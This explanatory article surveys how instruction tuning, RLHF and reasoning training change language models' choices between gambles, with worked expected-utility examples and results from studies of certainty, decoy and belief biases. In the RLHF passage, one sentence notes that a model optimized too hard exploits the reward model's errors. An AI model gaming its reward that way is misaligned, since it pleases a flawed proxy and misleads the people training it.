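# How instruction tuning, RLHF and reasoning training change economic rationality in language models

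## What is measured, and what each stage of training rewards

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers turn the model into an assistant in stages. They train it to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to give answers that raters prefer. Since about 2024, many have also trained it to reason step by step before it answers. Since 2022, researchers have given models from all these stages tests that economists and psychologists use on people, such as choosing between two gambles, dividing a budget, or answering the same question in two wordings. Most of these researchers describe the results in terms of rationality.

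Calling a language model "rational" can mean at least four things. Its choices may agree with expected value. They may be coherent, meaning that one fixed set of preferences could have produced them. They may be invariant, meaning that they stay the same when only the wording or order of the options changes. They may also be decisive, meaning that the model gives the same answer nearly every time. A model can have some of these properties and lack others, so the claim that training made a model "more rational" means little unless we know which ones were measured.

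### Expected value, expected utility and coherence

The differences show up in two questions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people in the 1970s. In the sure-money question, people choose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. In the long-odds question, they choose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000.

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. In the sure-money question, the $4,000 gamble has an expected value of 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200, compared with $3,000 for the sure money. In the long-odds question, the $4,000 gamble has an expected value of $800, compared with $750 for the alternative. Someone who chooses by expected value therefore takes the $4,000 gamble both times. Agreement with expected value is easy to score because every question has a right answer, except when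 the options tie.

Still, plenty of sensible people would take the certain $3,000, and it would be odd to call that a mistake. Economists make room for it with expected utility. They replace each payoff x with a number u(x), its utility, which stands for how much the chooser values that payoff, and then take the average as before. If u climbs more and more slowly as the money grows, the chooser is cautious about risk. Set u(0) = 0, which is harmless, since adding a constant to every utility never changes a comparison. The chooser then takes the certain $3,000 when

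u(3000) > 0.8 × u(4000)

and takes the $3,000 option at long odds when

0.25 × u(3000) > 0.20 × u(4000).

Multiplying both sides of the long-odds condition by four gives the sure-money condition. So taking the $3,000 option both times is coherent, even though it gives up expected value each time. The utility function u(x) = √x favors that option, since √3000 is about 54.8 and 0.8 × √4000 is about 50.6. So does any power function x^ρ with ρ between 0 and about 0.78. Taking the $4,000 gamble both times is also coherent, with u(x) = x. But no utility function allows someone to take the certain $3,000 and prefer the $4,000 gamble at long odds, because u(3000) would have to be both larger and smaller than 0.8 × u(4000). Many people make this pair of choices, a pattern psychologists call the certainty effect.

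The switch looks like a fault because the long-odds question is the sure-money question with a 75% chance of nothing placed in front of it, which turns the 80% chance into 20% and the certainty into 25%. This change should not affect the choice under the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options in the same proportion with the same third outcome does not reverse the preference between them. Independence is one of four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility in 1947. The others are completeness (the chooser can compare any two options), transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and continuity (a small enough change in the probabilities never overturns a strict preference). A chooser who satisfies all four acts as if maximizing the average of some u, and the converse also holds. Someone who switches could still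 have a fixed ranking of the four options here, and would then pass a weaker test of coherence that requires only a stable ranking. The usual standard for gambles is the stricter one, expected utility.

Papers on language models sometimes conflate expected value with expected utility. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) gave models this same pair of questions and wrote that under utility theory rational agents choose the option with the highest expected value. That holds only if u(x) = x. Their wording implies that a chooser who consistently takes the $3,000 is irrational, whereas under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that chooser is only cautious. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) test models on the four axioms and separately estimate the exponent ρ in u(x) = x^ρ, where ρ = 1 means choosing by expected value and a smaller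 ρ means caution.

### Invariance, decisiveness and what a score of zero means

A model's choice should not change when the experimenter swaps the two options on the page or writes "one chance in five" for 20%, because the payoffs and odds are the same. Tak and colleagues include this requirement, invariance, in coherence, which they define as a stable ordering that does not depend on framing or on how the experimenter elicits it. There is a case for keeping invariance separate, because a test can catch one failure and miss the other. A model that takes the certain $3,000 and the long-odds $4,000 in every wording and order is invariant, but no utility function fits its choices. A model that always answers "Option A" agrees with expected value every time if the experimenter always lists the $4,000 gamble as A, but never does if the order is reversed.

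Decisiveness arises as a question because a model draws its answers from probabilities, so that asking again can bring a different answer. Tak and colleagues record how often a model takes the gamble and fit an S-shaped curve to the frequencies:

P(gamble) = σ(τ × ΔU + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here ΔU is the gamble's advantage in utility over the alternative, b is a fixed bias towards or away from gambling, and τ sets the steepness of the curve. When τ is very large, the curve is close to a step, and the model almost always chooses the option with the higher utility under its own u. When τ and b are both zero, it chooses each option half the time. For example, if u(x) = x, b = 0 and τ = 0.01 per dollar, the $4,000 gamble is ahead by $200 in the sure-money question, and the model chooses it 88% of the time. In the long-odds question the gamble is ahead by only $50, and the model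 chooses it 62% of the time. With τ at 0.1 per dollar, both figures exceed 99%.

Many studies report a bias score rather than any of these properties directly. Itzhak and colleagues take the share of cases in which a model picks a target option when a supposedly irrelevant feature is present, and subtract the share when it is absent. In the running example, the target is the $3,000 option and the feature is certainty, so a model that takes the $3,000 in 90% of the sure-money questions and 70% of the long-odds questions scores 0.20. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the bias is in the same direction as people's. Five imaginary choosers, each facing both questions in both orders, would have the following results.

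| Chooser | Agrees with expected value | Fits a utility function | Unaffected by order | Same answer when asked again | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the $4,000 gamble | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Always the $3,000 option | no | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| $3,000 if certain, otherwise $4,000 | in one question of the two | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| Coin toss | half the time | no | yes, on average | no | 0 |
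| Always the option listed last | half the time | no | no | yes | 0 |

Four of the five choosers have no measured bias, and two of those four ignore the amounts of money. The coin-tosser's answers to these two questions don't prove that it is irrational, because a chooser for whom u(3000) equals exactly 0.8 × u(4000) is indifferent both times and can rationally toss a coin. A further choice, between a certain $4,000 and a certain $3,000, shows that it is irrational, because it takes the smaller sum half the time.

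Base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction, scored low on the certainty questions. Itzhak and colleagues measured 0.00 for the GPT-3 base model DaVinci, 0.03 for Mistral 7B and 0.09 for T5. These scores are not evidence that the models choose well. In another of their tests, which adds an inferior third product to a choice between two, DaVinci picked the last option almost every time. Across all orderings of the options, always picking the last one selects the target half the time before the third product is added and a third of the time after, for a score of about −0.17. DaVinci's two scores on that test were −0.15 and −0.17. On questions that always have two options, the same habit would give a score of exactly zero.

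Noise can also produce a bias score when preferences are stable. If the cautious chooser, whose u is the square root, sometimes errs according to the curve above, with τ = 0.5 and b = 0, it takes the certain $3,000 89% of the time and the $3,000 at long odds 63% of the time. It therefore scores 0.26, even though its utility function is the same in both choices. At long odds every utility difference is a quarter of its original size, so the same amount of noise changes more choices. Identifying the cause of a bias score therefore also requires a measure of decisiveness.

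### Why coherence matters

One can describe a coherent chooser as trying to maximize the average of u, and can use its past choices to predict new ones. But a finite list of choices never determines u exactly. For example, every exponent below 0.78 fits the person who takes the $3,000 twice. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, adds that the results of consistency tests on language models vary with the prompt, the model version and the domain. Rawat would use the tests to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

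An incoherent chooser, by contrast, can be exploited. Suppose a switcher holds a ticket with a 25% chance of $3,000, drawn in two steps. The first step voids the ticket three times in four, and a ticket that survives pays $3,000. For a dollar, a trader offers to swap it for a ticket with a 20% chance of $4,000, which goes through the same first step and then has an 80% chance of paying. The switcher prefers the 20% chance of $4,000 and accepts. If the new ticket survives the first step, the switcher prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, so it pays another dollar to swap back. It is now where it would have been without trading, minus two dollars. Decision theorists call such schemes money pumps. A chooser who foresaw the whole sequence could refuse the first trade, so the argument applies most strongly to one that takes each choice as it comes, as a model does when it answers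 separate prompts with no memory between them.

### What each stage of training rewards

In the first stage, text prediction, the developer shows the model human writing and penalizes it at each token by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If 70 of 100 otherwise identical passages continue with the writer taking the certain $3,000, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of 70%. This stage therefore rewards matching the spread of what people write, including their disagreements and inconsistencies. It does not specifically reward answering questions. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a base model may continue "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy.

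Instruction tuning keeps the same penalty but changes the text. The model trains on requests paired with example answers, and the developer applies the penalty only to the answer tokens. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts and about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Later recipes use around a million examples, according to Lambert, and take most of the answers from other models. Training rewards the model for matching the demonstrator's answer token by token. If the demonstrators took the certain $3,000 in one example and the $4,000 gamble at long odds in another, the model earns full credit by reproducing the switch.

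Preference training replaces the example answer with a comparison. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and had them rank the answers. They then fitted a reward model, a second network that gives each answer y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y), so that

P(raters prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

This is the same S-shaped curve as before, now with raters as the choosers, and Rawat points out that economists have long used it as the logit model of choice. It assumes that the raters' judgments are fairly consistent. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Lambert warns that people's preferences drift as they label many examples in a row, and depend on how the screen displays the options. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of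 the time.

With the reward model fixed, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the language model, written π, to

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀).

The average is over prompts and the model's own answers. KL measures how far π has moved from the starting model π₀, and β sets the weight of the penalty for moving. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model optimized too hard for high scores ends up exploiting the reward model's errors.

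The exact solution, which Rawat gives, multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales, so a smaller β makes the model more decisive. Suppose the starting model is evenly split between the certain $3,000 and the gamble, and three raters in four favour the cautious answer, which corresponds to a gap of ln 3 in reward. With β = 1, the trained model prefers caution at odds of three to one, just as the raters do. With β = 0.1, the odds become 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000 to one. Real training stops short of the exact solution but moves in the same direction, so a model can come to choose almost every time what only a modest majority of raters preferred.

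This objective doesn't require the model's habits to be consistent with each other. Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter, and in Ouyang and colleagues' setup each round of learning uses one prompt and one answer. So the training never compares the model's answer to the sure-money question with its answer to the long-odds question. If raters prefer the certain $3,000 in the first and the bigger prize in the second, a model earns the most reward by choosing the same way.

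Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against their probabilities under the starting model, so it also rewards agreement with a set of comparisons. These comparisons don't have to come from humans. *Tulu 3* (2024) tried both DPO and reinforcement learning, and built synthetic preference data from answers by the model in training and by other models.

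Reasoning training changes the judge. The model writes out its steps, z, before giving a final answer y, and a program checks the answer against the known solution or runs it through tests. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, set this objective beside that of RLHF, from which it differs by swapping the learned score for a check:

maximize the average of 1{y is correct},

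where the term in braces counts as 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails. The usual name is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert illustrates it with the sum of the primes below 20: a response ending in 77 earns 1, however it got there. The developer samples many attempts at each problem, strengthens those that succeeded, and returns to the same problems again and again. Problems that the model always or never solves teach it nothing, so many developers keep only those it solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Many also drop the KL term, since a correct sum is harder to fake than a pleasing answer, and this leaves the model freer to move away from where it started.

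In the running example, training of this kind can reward the answer $3,200 to "What is the expected value of an 80% chance of $4,000?", but it can't reward an answer to "Which would you choose?", because that question has no answer key. If a reasoning model goes on to choose by expected value, the habit has carried over from calculating to choosing. Training does not always carry over to other tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues found that models with reasoning training in mathematics did poorly on open-ended chat and creative writing, scoring 10 to 25 points lower on average than models that had learned to reason under a preference-based reward.

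Those better-scoring models came from a hybrid method, in which the model writes out its reasoning and a reward model fitted to human preferences then scores the final answer. This method trains step-by-step reasoning without checkable rewards, although the two are usually used together. For each model, Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a twin with the same setup but no reasoning, so a difference between the two can be attributed to the reasoning alone.

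Comparisons between released models seldom isolate the effect of one training stage. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025, began with supervised training on examples of reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems. They next fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 filtered samples, a quarter of them general queries, and finished with a round that mixed checkable rewards with preference rewards. Other developers skip the reinforcement learning and train a smaller model to imitate a reasoning model's worked solutions. Lambert reports that by 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then merging their skills into one final model. When a reasoning model and a conversational model choose differently between gambles, the difference may therefore come from the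 checkable rewards, the preference data, the imitated solutions, or the extra text the model writes before it answers.

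## 2022 to 2025: instruction tuning and human-like biases

The first researchers to test language models for human-like biases could not separate the effects of different training stages, because they used the models as OpenAI had released them. Their results seemed to conflict. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, reported that GPT-3 made many of the mistakes people make. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, also found such mistakes in GPT-3, but almost none in ChatGPT. This suggested that further training was reducing these mistakes. Itzhak and colleagues then compared models before and after tuning, and found that several human-like biases had grown stronger.

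### GPT-3 makes human mistakes, ChatGPT mostly doesn't

Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3 as if it were a participant in a psychology experiment. They first gave its largest version, DaVinci, 12 well-known problems from psychology. It answered six correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six. One problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. GPT-3 judged it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Many of these problems were probably in GPT-3's training text, and small changes to them led to large errors. Another problem concerns a taxi accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. When the researchers asked how likely it was that the cab was black, GPT-3 answered 20%, although the city had no black cabs.

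Binz and Schulz then tested GPT-3 on about 13,000 choices between gambles. DaVinci, the largest version, gave up less expected value than random choice would have, but more than people did. The three smaller versions did no better than chance. In the journal version of the paper, Binz and Schulz (2023) also varied the wording, currency and option labels on 2,500 of these gambles, and DaVinci did better than chance under 10 of the 12 combinations.

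To look for biases, they repeated Kahneman and Tversky's comparisons between pairs of questions and recorded the probability that GPT-3 gave each option. They reported three of the six human biases they looked for, including the certainty effect, but the evidence for that effect is uneven. GPT-3 chose the $4,000 gamble 28% of the time when the alternative was a certain $3,000, and 22% of the time when both payoffs were unlikely, whereas people choose the gamble more often in the second case.

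GPT-3 did show the human pattern on a different pair of questions. The first is a choice between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 with a 33% chance, $2,400 with a 66% chance, and nothing with a 1% chance. GPT-3 took the gamble 20% of the time. The second question replaces a 66% chance of $2,400 with a 66% chance of nothing in both options, which leaves a choice between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. GPT-3 took the $2,500 option 39% of the time, although under the independence axiom the replacement shouldn't affect the choice.

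GPT-3's choices in another comparison look more like noise than bias. It chose a 45% chance of $6,000 over a 90% chance of $3,000 only 6% of the time. When the chances were 0.1% and 0.2%, it chose the larger prize 49% of the time, whereas most people prefer the larger prize at such small chances. A chooser with stable preferences but noisy choices would also end up near 50%, because dividing both chances by 450 makes the difference in expected utility 450 times smaller.

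GPT-3's largest inconsistency in the running example does not count as a human bias. In a two-stage version of the long-odds question, the player chooses in advance between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, but the game has a 75% chance of ending with nothing before that choice takes effect. The prizes and overall chances are the same as in the one-stage version, yet GPT-3 took the $4,000 gamble 67% of the time in two stages and 22% of the time in one. People tend to overlook the first stage and take the certain money, a pattern called the isolation effect. Because GPT-3 moved in the opposite direction, Binz and Schulz list the isolation effect among the biases it did not show. Testing only for human biases can therefore miss a 45-point failure of invariance.

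Hagendorff and colleagues used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, how long does it take to fill half the cave? The answer is 59 days, but it is tempting to say 30. The team prepared 150 new puzzles, so that the models couldn't answer by recalling the famous originals, and gave them to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 onwards and to about 450 people.

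The smallest models mostly gave senseless answers. As the models got better at following the questions, they gave the tempting but wrong answer more often. The GPT-3 version text-davinci-003 gave it 80% of the time and solved 5% of the puzzles, whereas people gave it 55% of the time and solved 38%. ChatGPT, however, gave it 15% of the time with GPT-3.5 and never with GPT-4, which solved 96% of the puzzles.

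Model size probably doesn't explain the change, because OpenAI made the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT by tuning text-davinci-003 further for chat. ChatGPT usually wrote out its steps, which helped a little. When the team asked for the shortest possible answer, GPT-4 gave the tempting wrong answer 10% of the time but still solved 88% of the puzzles. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that changes to the training on human feedback may have contributed, and that the training data probably contained similar puzzles. Two solved examples in the prompt raised text-davinci-003's accuracy on one type of puzzle from 2% to 92%. OpenAI had disclosed too little for them to determine the cause.

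These results are consistent with those on gambles. The bat puzzle, unlike the choice between a certain $3,000 and a gamble, has a correct answer that a developer can reward. GPT-4 never gave the tempting answer when it was free to write out its steps, but Itzhak and colleagues still measured a certainty effect of 0.23 in it. In 2026, researchers again studied whether thinking before answering reduces bias, this time with reasoning models.

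### Three tests, before and after tuning

Itzhak and colleagues used three tests, each with a control set of questions and a treatment set that adds a supposedly irrelevant feature. The bias score is the share of answers that choose the target option in the treatment set minus the share that choose it in the control set.

The certainty test has 335 control questions and 504 treatment questions. They are modelled on the long-odds and sure-money questions, but use different amounts and wordings, with the options in both orders. The target option is the smaller, safer prize.

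In the control version of the decoy test, a buyer chooses between a phone for $130 with a quality rating of 40 and a phone for $350 with a rating of 60. The treatment version adds a third phone, for $438, with a rating of 60. Nobody has a reason to buy it, because the $350 phone is just as good and cheaper. Yet adding it makes people more likely to choose the $350 phone, which is therefore called the target. A buyer who picks the $130 phone from two and the $350 phone from three has no fixed ranking of phones, and so fails even the weaker test of coherence. The team also used cars, frying pans and houses, and made the more expensive product the target in some versions and the cheaper one in others.

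In the belief test, the model judges whether arguments are logically valid. For example, all diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the transparent gems might all be of other kinds. People accept such arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion. The control version replaces diamonds and gems with made-up words. The target here is the correct answer, and the treatment questions are those in which belief and logic agree: valid arguments with believable conclusions, and invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. A positive score means the model judges these more accurately than arguments with made-up words. This could partly reflect trouble with the made-up words themselves.

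The team compared the GPT-3 base model, DaVinci, with its successors text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. They also compared Google's open base model, T5, with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5.

| Test | DaVinci (base) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | T5 (base) | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief, valid arguments | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
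| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Decoy, dearer target | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Decoy, cheaper target | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 |

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning and RLHF either introduce human-like biases or amplify those already there.

The certainty and belief scores all rise with tuning, but the decoy scores are mixed. In the GPT-3 family, they mostly rise from below zero towards zero, which would also happen if tuning merely weakened DaVinci's tendency to pick the last option. Flan-T5 moved towards the human bias when the target was the cheaper product and away from it when the target was the more expensive one. Without a decoy, it already chose the more expensive product nearly every time, so that score had no room to rise. When the decoy was added, Flan-T5 sometimes chose it, which lowered the bias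 score even though choosing a product plainly worse than another on the list is a worse mistake than the human one.

GPT-4, whose base version OpenAI has not released, had the highest score with a more expensive target, at 0.38 when the prompt included one example. It scored lower than text-davinci-003 on the certainty and belief tests. It also did not choose an option in about 17% of the certainty questions when the prompt had no example. Some of these responses contained a statement that it had no personal preferences, and others contained the start of an expected-value calculation.

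A positive score indicates only the direction of one shift, and a model can share that shift with people while differing from them in most other choices. In 2026, researchers used Psych-201, a large collection of psychological experiments, to study the broader question of whether tuned models choose more like people overall.

### Did tuning create the biases?

The claim that tuning introduced the certainty effect depends on the base models not having it. DaVinci's score of 0.00 does not establish this. Itzhak and colleagues report in an appendix that DaVinci chose the first option listed in 100% of both the control and treatment questions. The order of the options determined every choice, so the answers don't show how DaVinci would treat guaranteed money. T5 had a weaker bias toward one position, choosing the second option in 69% of the control questions and 68% of the treatment questions.

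The habit of choosing the first option also makes some of the tuned models' scores harder to interpret. In the certainty test, text-davinci-002 chose the first option in 87% of the control questions but only 64% of the treatment questions. A model that preferred the $3,000 in both would score above zero without any certainty effect if the habit hid this preference more often in the control questions. The habit was much weaker in text-davinci-003, which chose the first option in 57% of control questions and 44% of treatment questions, so its score of 0.67 is harder to attribute to the habit.

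The team also scored the two kinds of model differently. For tuned models, they took the choice from the model's written answer. Base models often don't answer in a usable form, so the team computed how probable each possible answer was as a continuation of the question. An answer such as "Option 2" might score highly just because it is a common phrase, so they corrected for this by comparing each answer's probability after the question with its probability after the bare word "Answer:". They counted the answer with the highest corrected score as the model's choice. When they tried a similar method on the tuned models, they got similar results "on a smaller scale", so the change of method may account for part of the gap between base and tuned models.

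Counting only the top answer also hides small preferences. In both of Binz and Schulz's certainty pairs, GPT-3 gave the gamble a probability below 50%, whether or not the alternative was certain. If they had counted only the most likely answer, GPT-3 would have taken the safer option in all four questions and scored zero for the certainty effect, even though its probability of gambling rose by 18 percentage points in one pair. A certainty effect in one study is therefore compatible with a score of zero in the other. However, the two teams may have tested different models, since Binz and Schulz call theirs only "Davinci", and OpenAI also used that name, with version numbers, for tuned models.

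Itzhak and colleagues tested whether base models scored low because they did not understand the format. They put a few unrelated choices before each question, such as one between a white shirt and a black shirt. This made no significant difference for DaVinci and T5, so the team concluded that trouble with the format does not explain the low scores. Examples can reduce the bias in a tuned model. A single example lowered the certainty score of text-davinci-003 from 0.67 to 0.43.

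The rise from 0.24 for text-davinci-002 to 0.67 for text-davinci-003 is the paper's main evidence that RLHF adds to the bias. Itzhak and colleagues describe text-davinci-002 as a model with instruction tuning only, and text-davinci-003 as one with RLHF as well. Hagendorff and colleagues, however, write that OpenAI had used RLHF since text-davinci-002. OpenAI did not publish the details of either model, and they may differ in other ways, so the rise can't be confidently attributed to RLHF.

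T5 and Flan-T5 make a cleaner pair because Google published the method that turned one into the other. On the certainty test, the score rose from 0.09 for T5 to 0.17 for Flan-T5, which was not a statistically significant difference. On the belief test, it rose significantly, by about 0.4 for both kinds of argument. Flan-T5 was also better at logic, and a model needs some ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones before it can show much belief bias. GPT-4, which judged 84% of the arguments correctly, had lower belief scores than either tuned version of GPT-3. Belief bias rose and then fell as the models improved, much as the tempting answers did in Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles.

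The design of the certainty test is also ambiguous. A test of expected utility has to keep the ratio between the two probabilities the same, as in the paper's own example, where 100% against 80% becomes 25% against 20%. But an appendix describes a constant gap in percentage points. Under that rule, 100% against 80% could become 50% against 30%, which makes the smaller prize relatively more likely than before. A coherent chooser could then switch to the smaller prize in the control questions and would get a negative score. A constant gap could therefore explain negative scores, but it cannot explain the tuned models' positive scores.

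### Crossing two base models with two instruction datasets

Two years later, members of the same group revised their account in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). They asked whether a tuned model's biases come from its base model, its instruction data, or chance events during tuning. They started from an exception to their earlier finding, OLMo-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data as well as the model. With the institute's instruction tuning, OLMo's certainty score fell from 0.00 to −0.13, so the tuned model took the smaller prize less often when that prize was certain. Its belief score for valid arguments fell from 0.04 to −0.32, while T5's rose from −0.03 to 0.50. However, OLMo's belief score for invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53.

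OLMo and T5 differ in both base model and instruction data, so either could be responsible for their biases. To separate the two, Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model on the other's dataset as well as its own, a method they call cross-tuning. One dataset was Flan, which contains more than 1,000 language tasks written as single questions and answers. The other was Tulu-2, a smaller collection of conversations with an assistant. If the instruction data shapes the biases, OLMo and T5 should show more similar biases when trained on the same dataset. If the base model shapes them, each should keep its own pattern of biases on either dataset.

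To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model instead of all its weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They trained each of the four combinations three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the added matrices. The 12 resulting models kept at least 85% of the gain that full tuning had brought on a general knowledge exam.

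They tested the models for 32 biases. Two were the certainty effect and the belief bias for valid arguments. The other 30 came from an existing set of 30,000 questions about decisions by managers. These range from loss aversion to stereotyping, and many have little to do with economic choice. In the test for anchoring, a manager decides what share of some equipment to set aside for a project. The treatment version first asks whether the share will be more than 74%. The score is the difference between the control and treatment answers divided by the larger one, so a model that answers 50% in the control and 70% in the treatment scores 20/70, or about 0.29.

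Each model now has 32 scores, which one can treat as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. The researchers divided the points into two groups, first by base model and then by instruction dataset, and measured how well each division separated them. For one model, let a be its average distance from the other members of its own group, and b its average distance from the members of the other group. Its silhouette is

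(b − a) ÷ max(a, b),

and the silhouette score of a division is the average over all models. A score near 1 means two tight and distant groups, and a score near 0 means that models are no closer to their own group than to the other.

Grouping the models by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping them by instruction dataset and an average of 0.014 for random groupings. An algorithm that looked for two groups without using labels also scored 0.104. Base model separated the models better than instruction dataset did, but both scores are small. Two models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and two with different bases were 1.33 apart, or about 12% further. The corresponding difference for instruction datasets was about 4%. When each model was described in more detail, with a separate score for each of 200 scenarios per bias, grouping by base model scored 0.066 and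 grouping by instruction dataset scored 0.034, both statistically significant. Instruction data therefore had a detectable effect, but a smaller one than the base model.

These are the scores from the three runs of each combination on the two tests carried over from the earlier paper.

| Base model and dataset | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo with Tulu-2 | −0.15, −0.02, 0.16 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 |
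| OLMo with Flan | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 |
| T5 with Tulu-2 | −0.07, 0.12, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 |
| T5 with Flan | 0.25, −0.01, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |

On the belief test, all six OLMo models scored below zero and all six T5 models scored above it, whichever dataset they were trained on. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the base model determines the direction of a bias. The results for the certainty effect are much less clear. Four of the six OLMo scores are negative and four of the six T5 scores are positive, but several are too close to zero to count as negative or positive.

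Variation between seeds also weakens the earlier comparisons between single models. With the same base model, data and settings, the certainty score of OLMo with Tulu-2 ranged from −0.15 to 0.16. This spread of 0.31 exceeds the rise from DaVinci to text-davinci-002. Scores may vary less with full tuning of bigger models, and the 0.67 of text-davinci-003 lies well outside this range. But a different seed can change the sign of a score, so one tuned model is not enough to show what a type of training does. Some other biases varied even more. The score for in-group bias (favouring members of one's own group) was −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 in the three runs of T5 with Flan. Averaging over seeds helped, and the averages correlated with the scores of the original tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

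To check the result outside their own training setup, the researchers took six models that others had already fully tuned. Three were based on Llama-2-7B and three on Mistral-7B, and each trio included models trained on Tulu-2 and models trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, compared with 0.014 for grouping by instruction dataset. The pattern is the same, but the sample is too small to establish statistical significance. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so even the best-scoring division would have a one in 10 probability of arising by chance, above the usual 5% threshold.

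The comparison also depends on the choice of base models and datasets. T5 and OLMo differ in size and architecture as well as training text, so the result applies to the base model as a whole and can't be attributed to its training text alone. Flan and Tulu-2 both train a model to give useful answers, and neither was designed to change how it handles risk. A dataset that always rewarded choosing the certain prize might well affect a model's biases more than the choice of base model does. Cross-tuning covered only instruction tuning, so it does not test the earlier claim that RLHF amplifies biases.

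### How tuning can amplify a bias it did not create

The two papers are consistent if a base model can have a bias that barely shows in its answers. Itzhak and colleagues call this a latent bias, as opposed to the observed bias that a test measures. They suggest that pretraining determines the latent bias and tuning changes how strongly it shows in the answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose two pulls determine a base model's choice, and their sum is z in the curve σ(z) from the previous section, with positive values favouring the $3,000 option. One pull has a strength of 3 and favours whichever option comes first. The other has a strength of 0.5 and favours the $3,000 option when the money is certain, but works against it at long odds.

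In the sure-money question, the pulls add up to 3.5 when the $3,000 comes first, so the model takes it 97% of the time. When it comes last, they add up to −2.5 and the model takes it 8% of the time, for an average of 52%. At long odds the average is 48%, so the bias score is only about 0.05. A researcher who counted only the most likely answer would see the model always pick the first option and would record a score of exactly zero, as with DaVinci.

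Now suppose that instruction tuning teaches the model to respond to the content of a question, and the pull of the first position drops from 3 to 0.2. The averages become 62% and 38%, and the bias score rises from 0.05 to 0.24, even though the model's leaning about money hasn't changed. For a base model with the opposite leaning, the score would go from −0.05 to −0.24. If tuning also made the models more decisive by raising the pull of the content from 0.5 to 2, the scores would reach 0.76 and −0.76.

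Several of the findings fit this account. DaVinci always chose by position, while text-davinci-003 did so only weakly. Adding a single example to the prompt shrank text-davinci-003's certainty effect by about a third, without any change to the model. T5's belief score was about 0.1 after the shortened tuning on Flan. The score was in the same direction but about five times as large, at 0.50, in the original Flan-T5, which had full tuning on far more data.

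However, the claim that pretraining set the directions of OLMo's and T5's latent biases is inferred from how their tuned versions behaved, because the base versions scored close to zero on the belief test for valid arguments. A more direct test would measure the base models' probabilities with each order of the options, as Binz and Schulz did with GPT-3, and check whether the small shifts in the base models predict the large ones after tuning.

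The same base model can also shift in opposite directions on a bias depending on its instruction data. Mental accounting is the habit of treating money differently because of an arbitrary label, such as whether it came from a bonus or a salary. OLMo scored −0.09, −0.19 and −0.36 on this bias after tuning on Tulu-2, and 0.00, 0.31 and 0.13 after tuning on Flan.

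## 2023 to 2025: are chat models' choices consistent?

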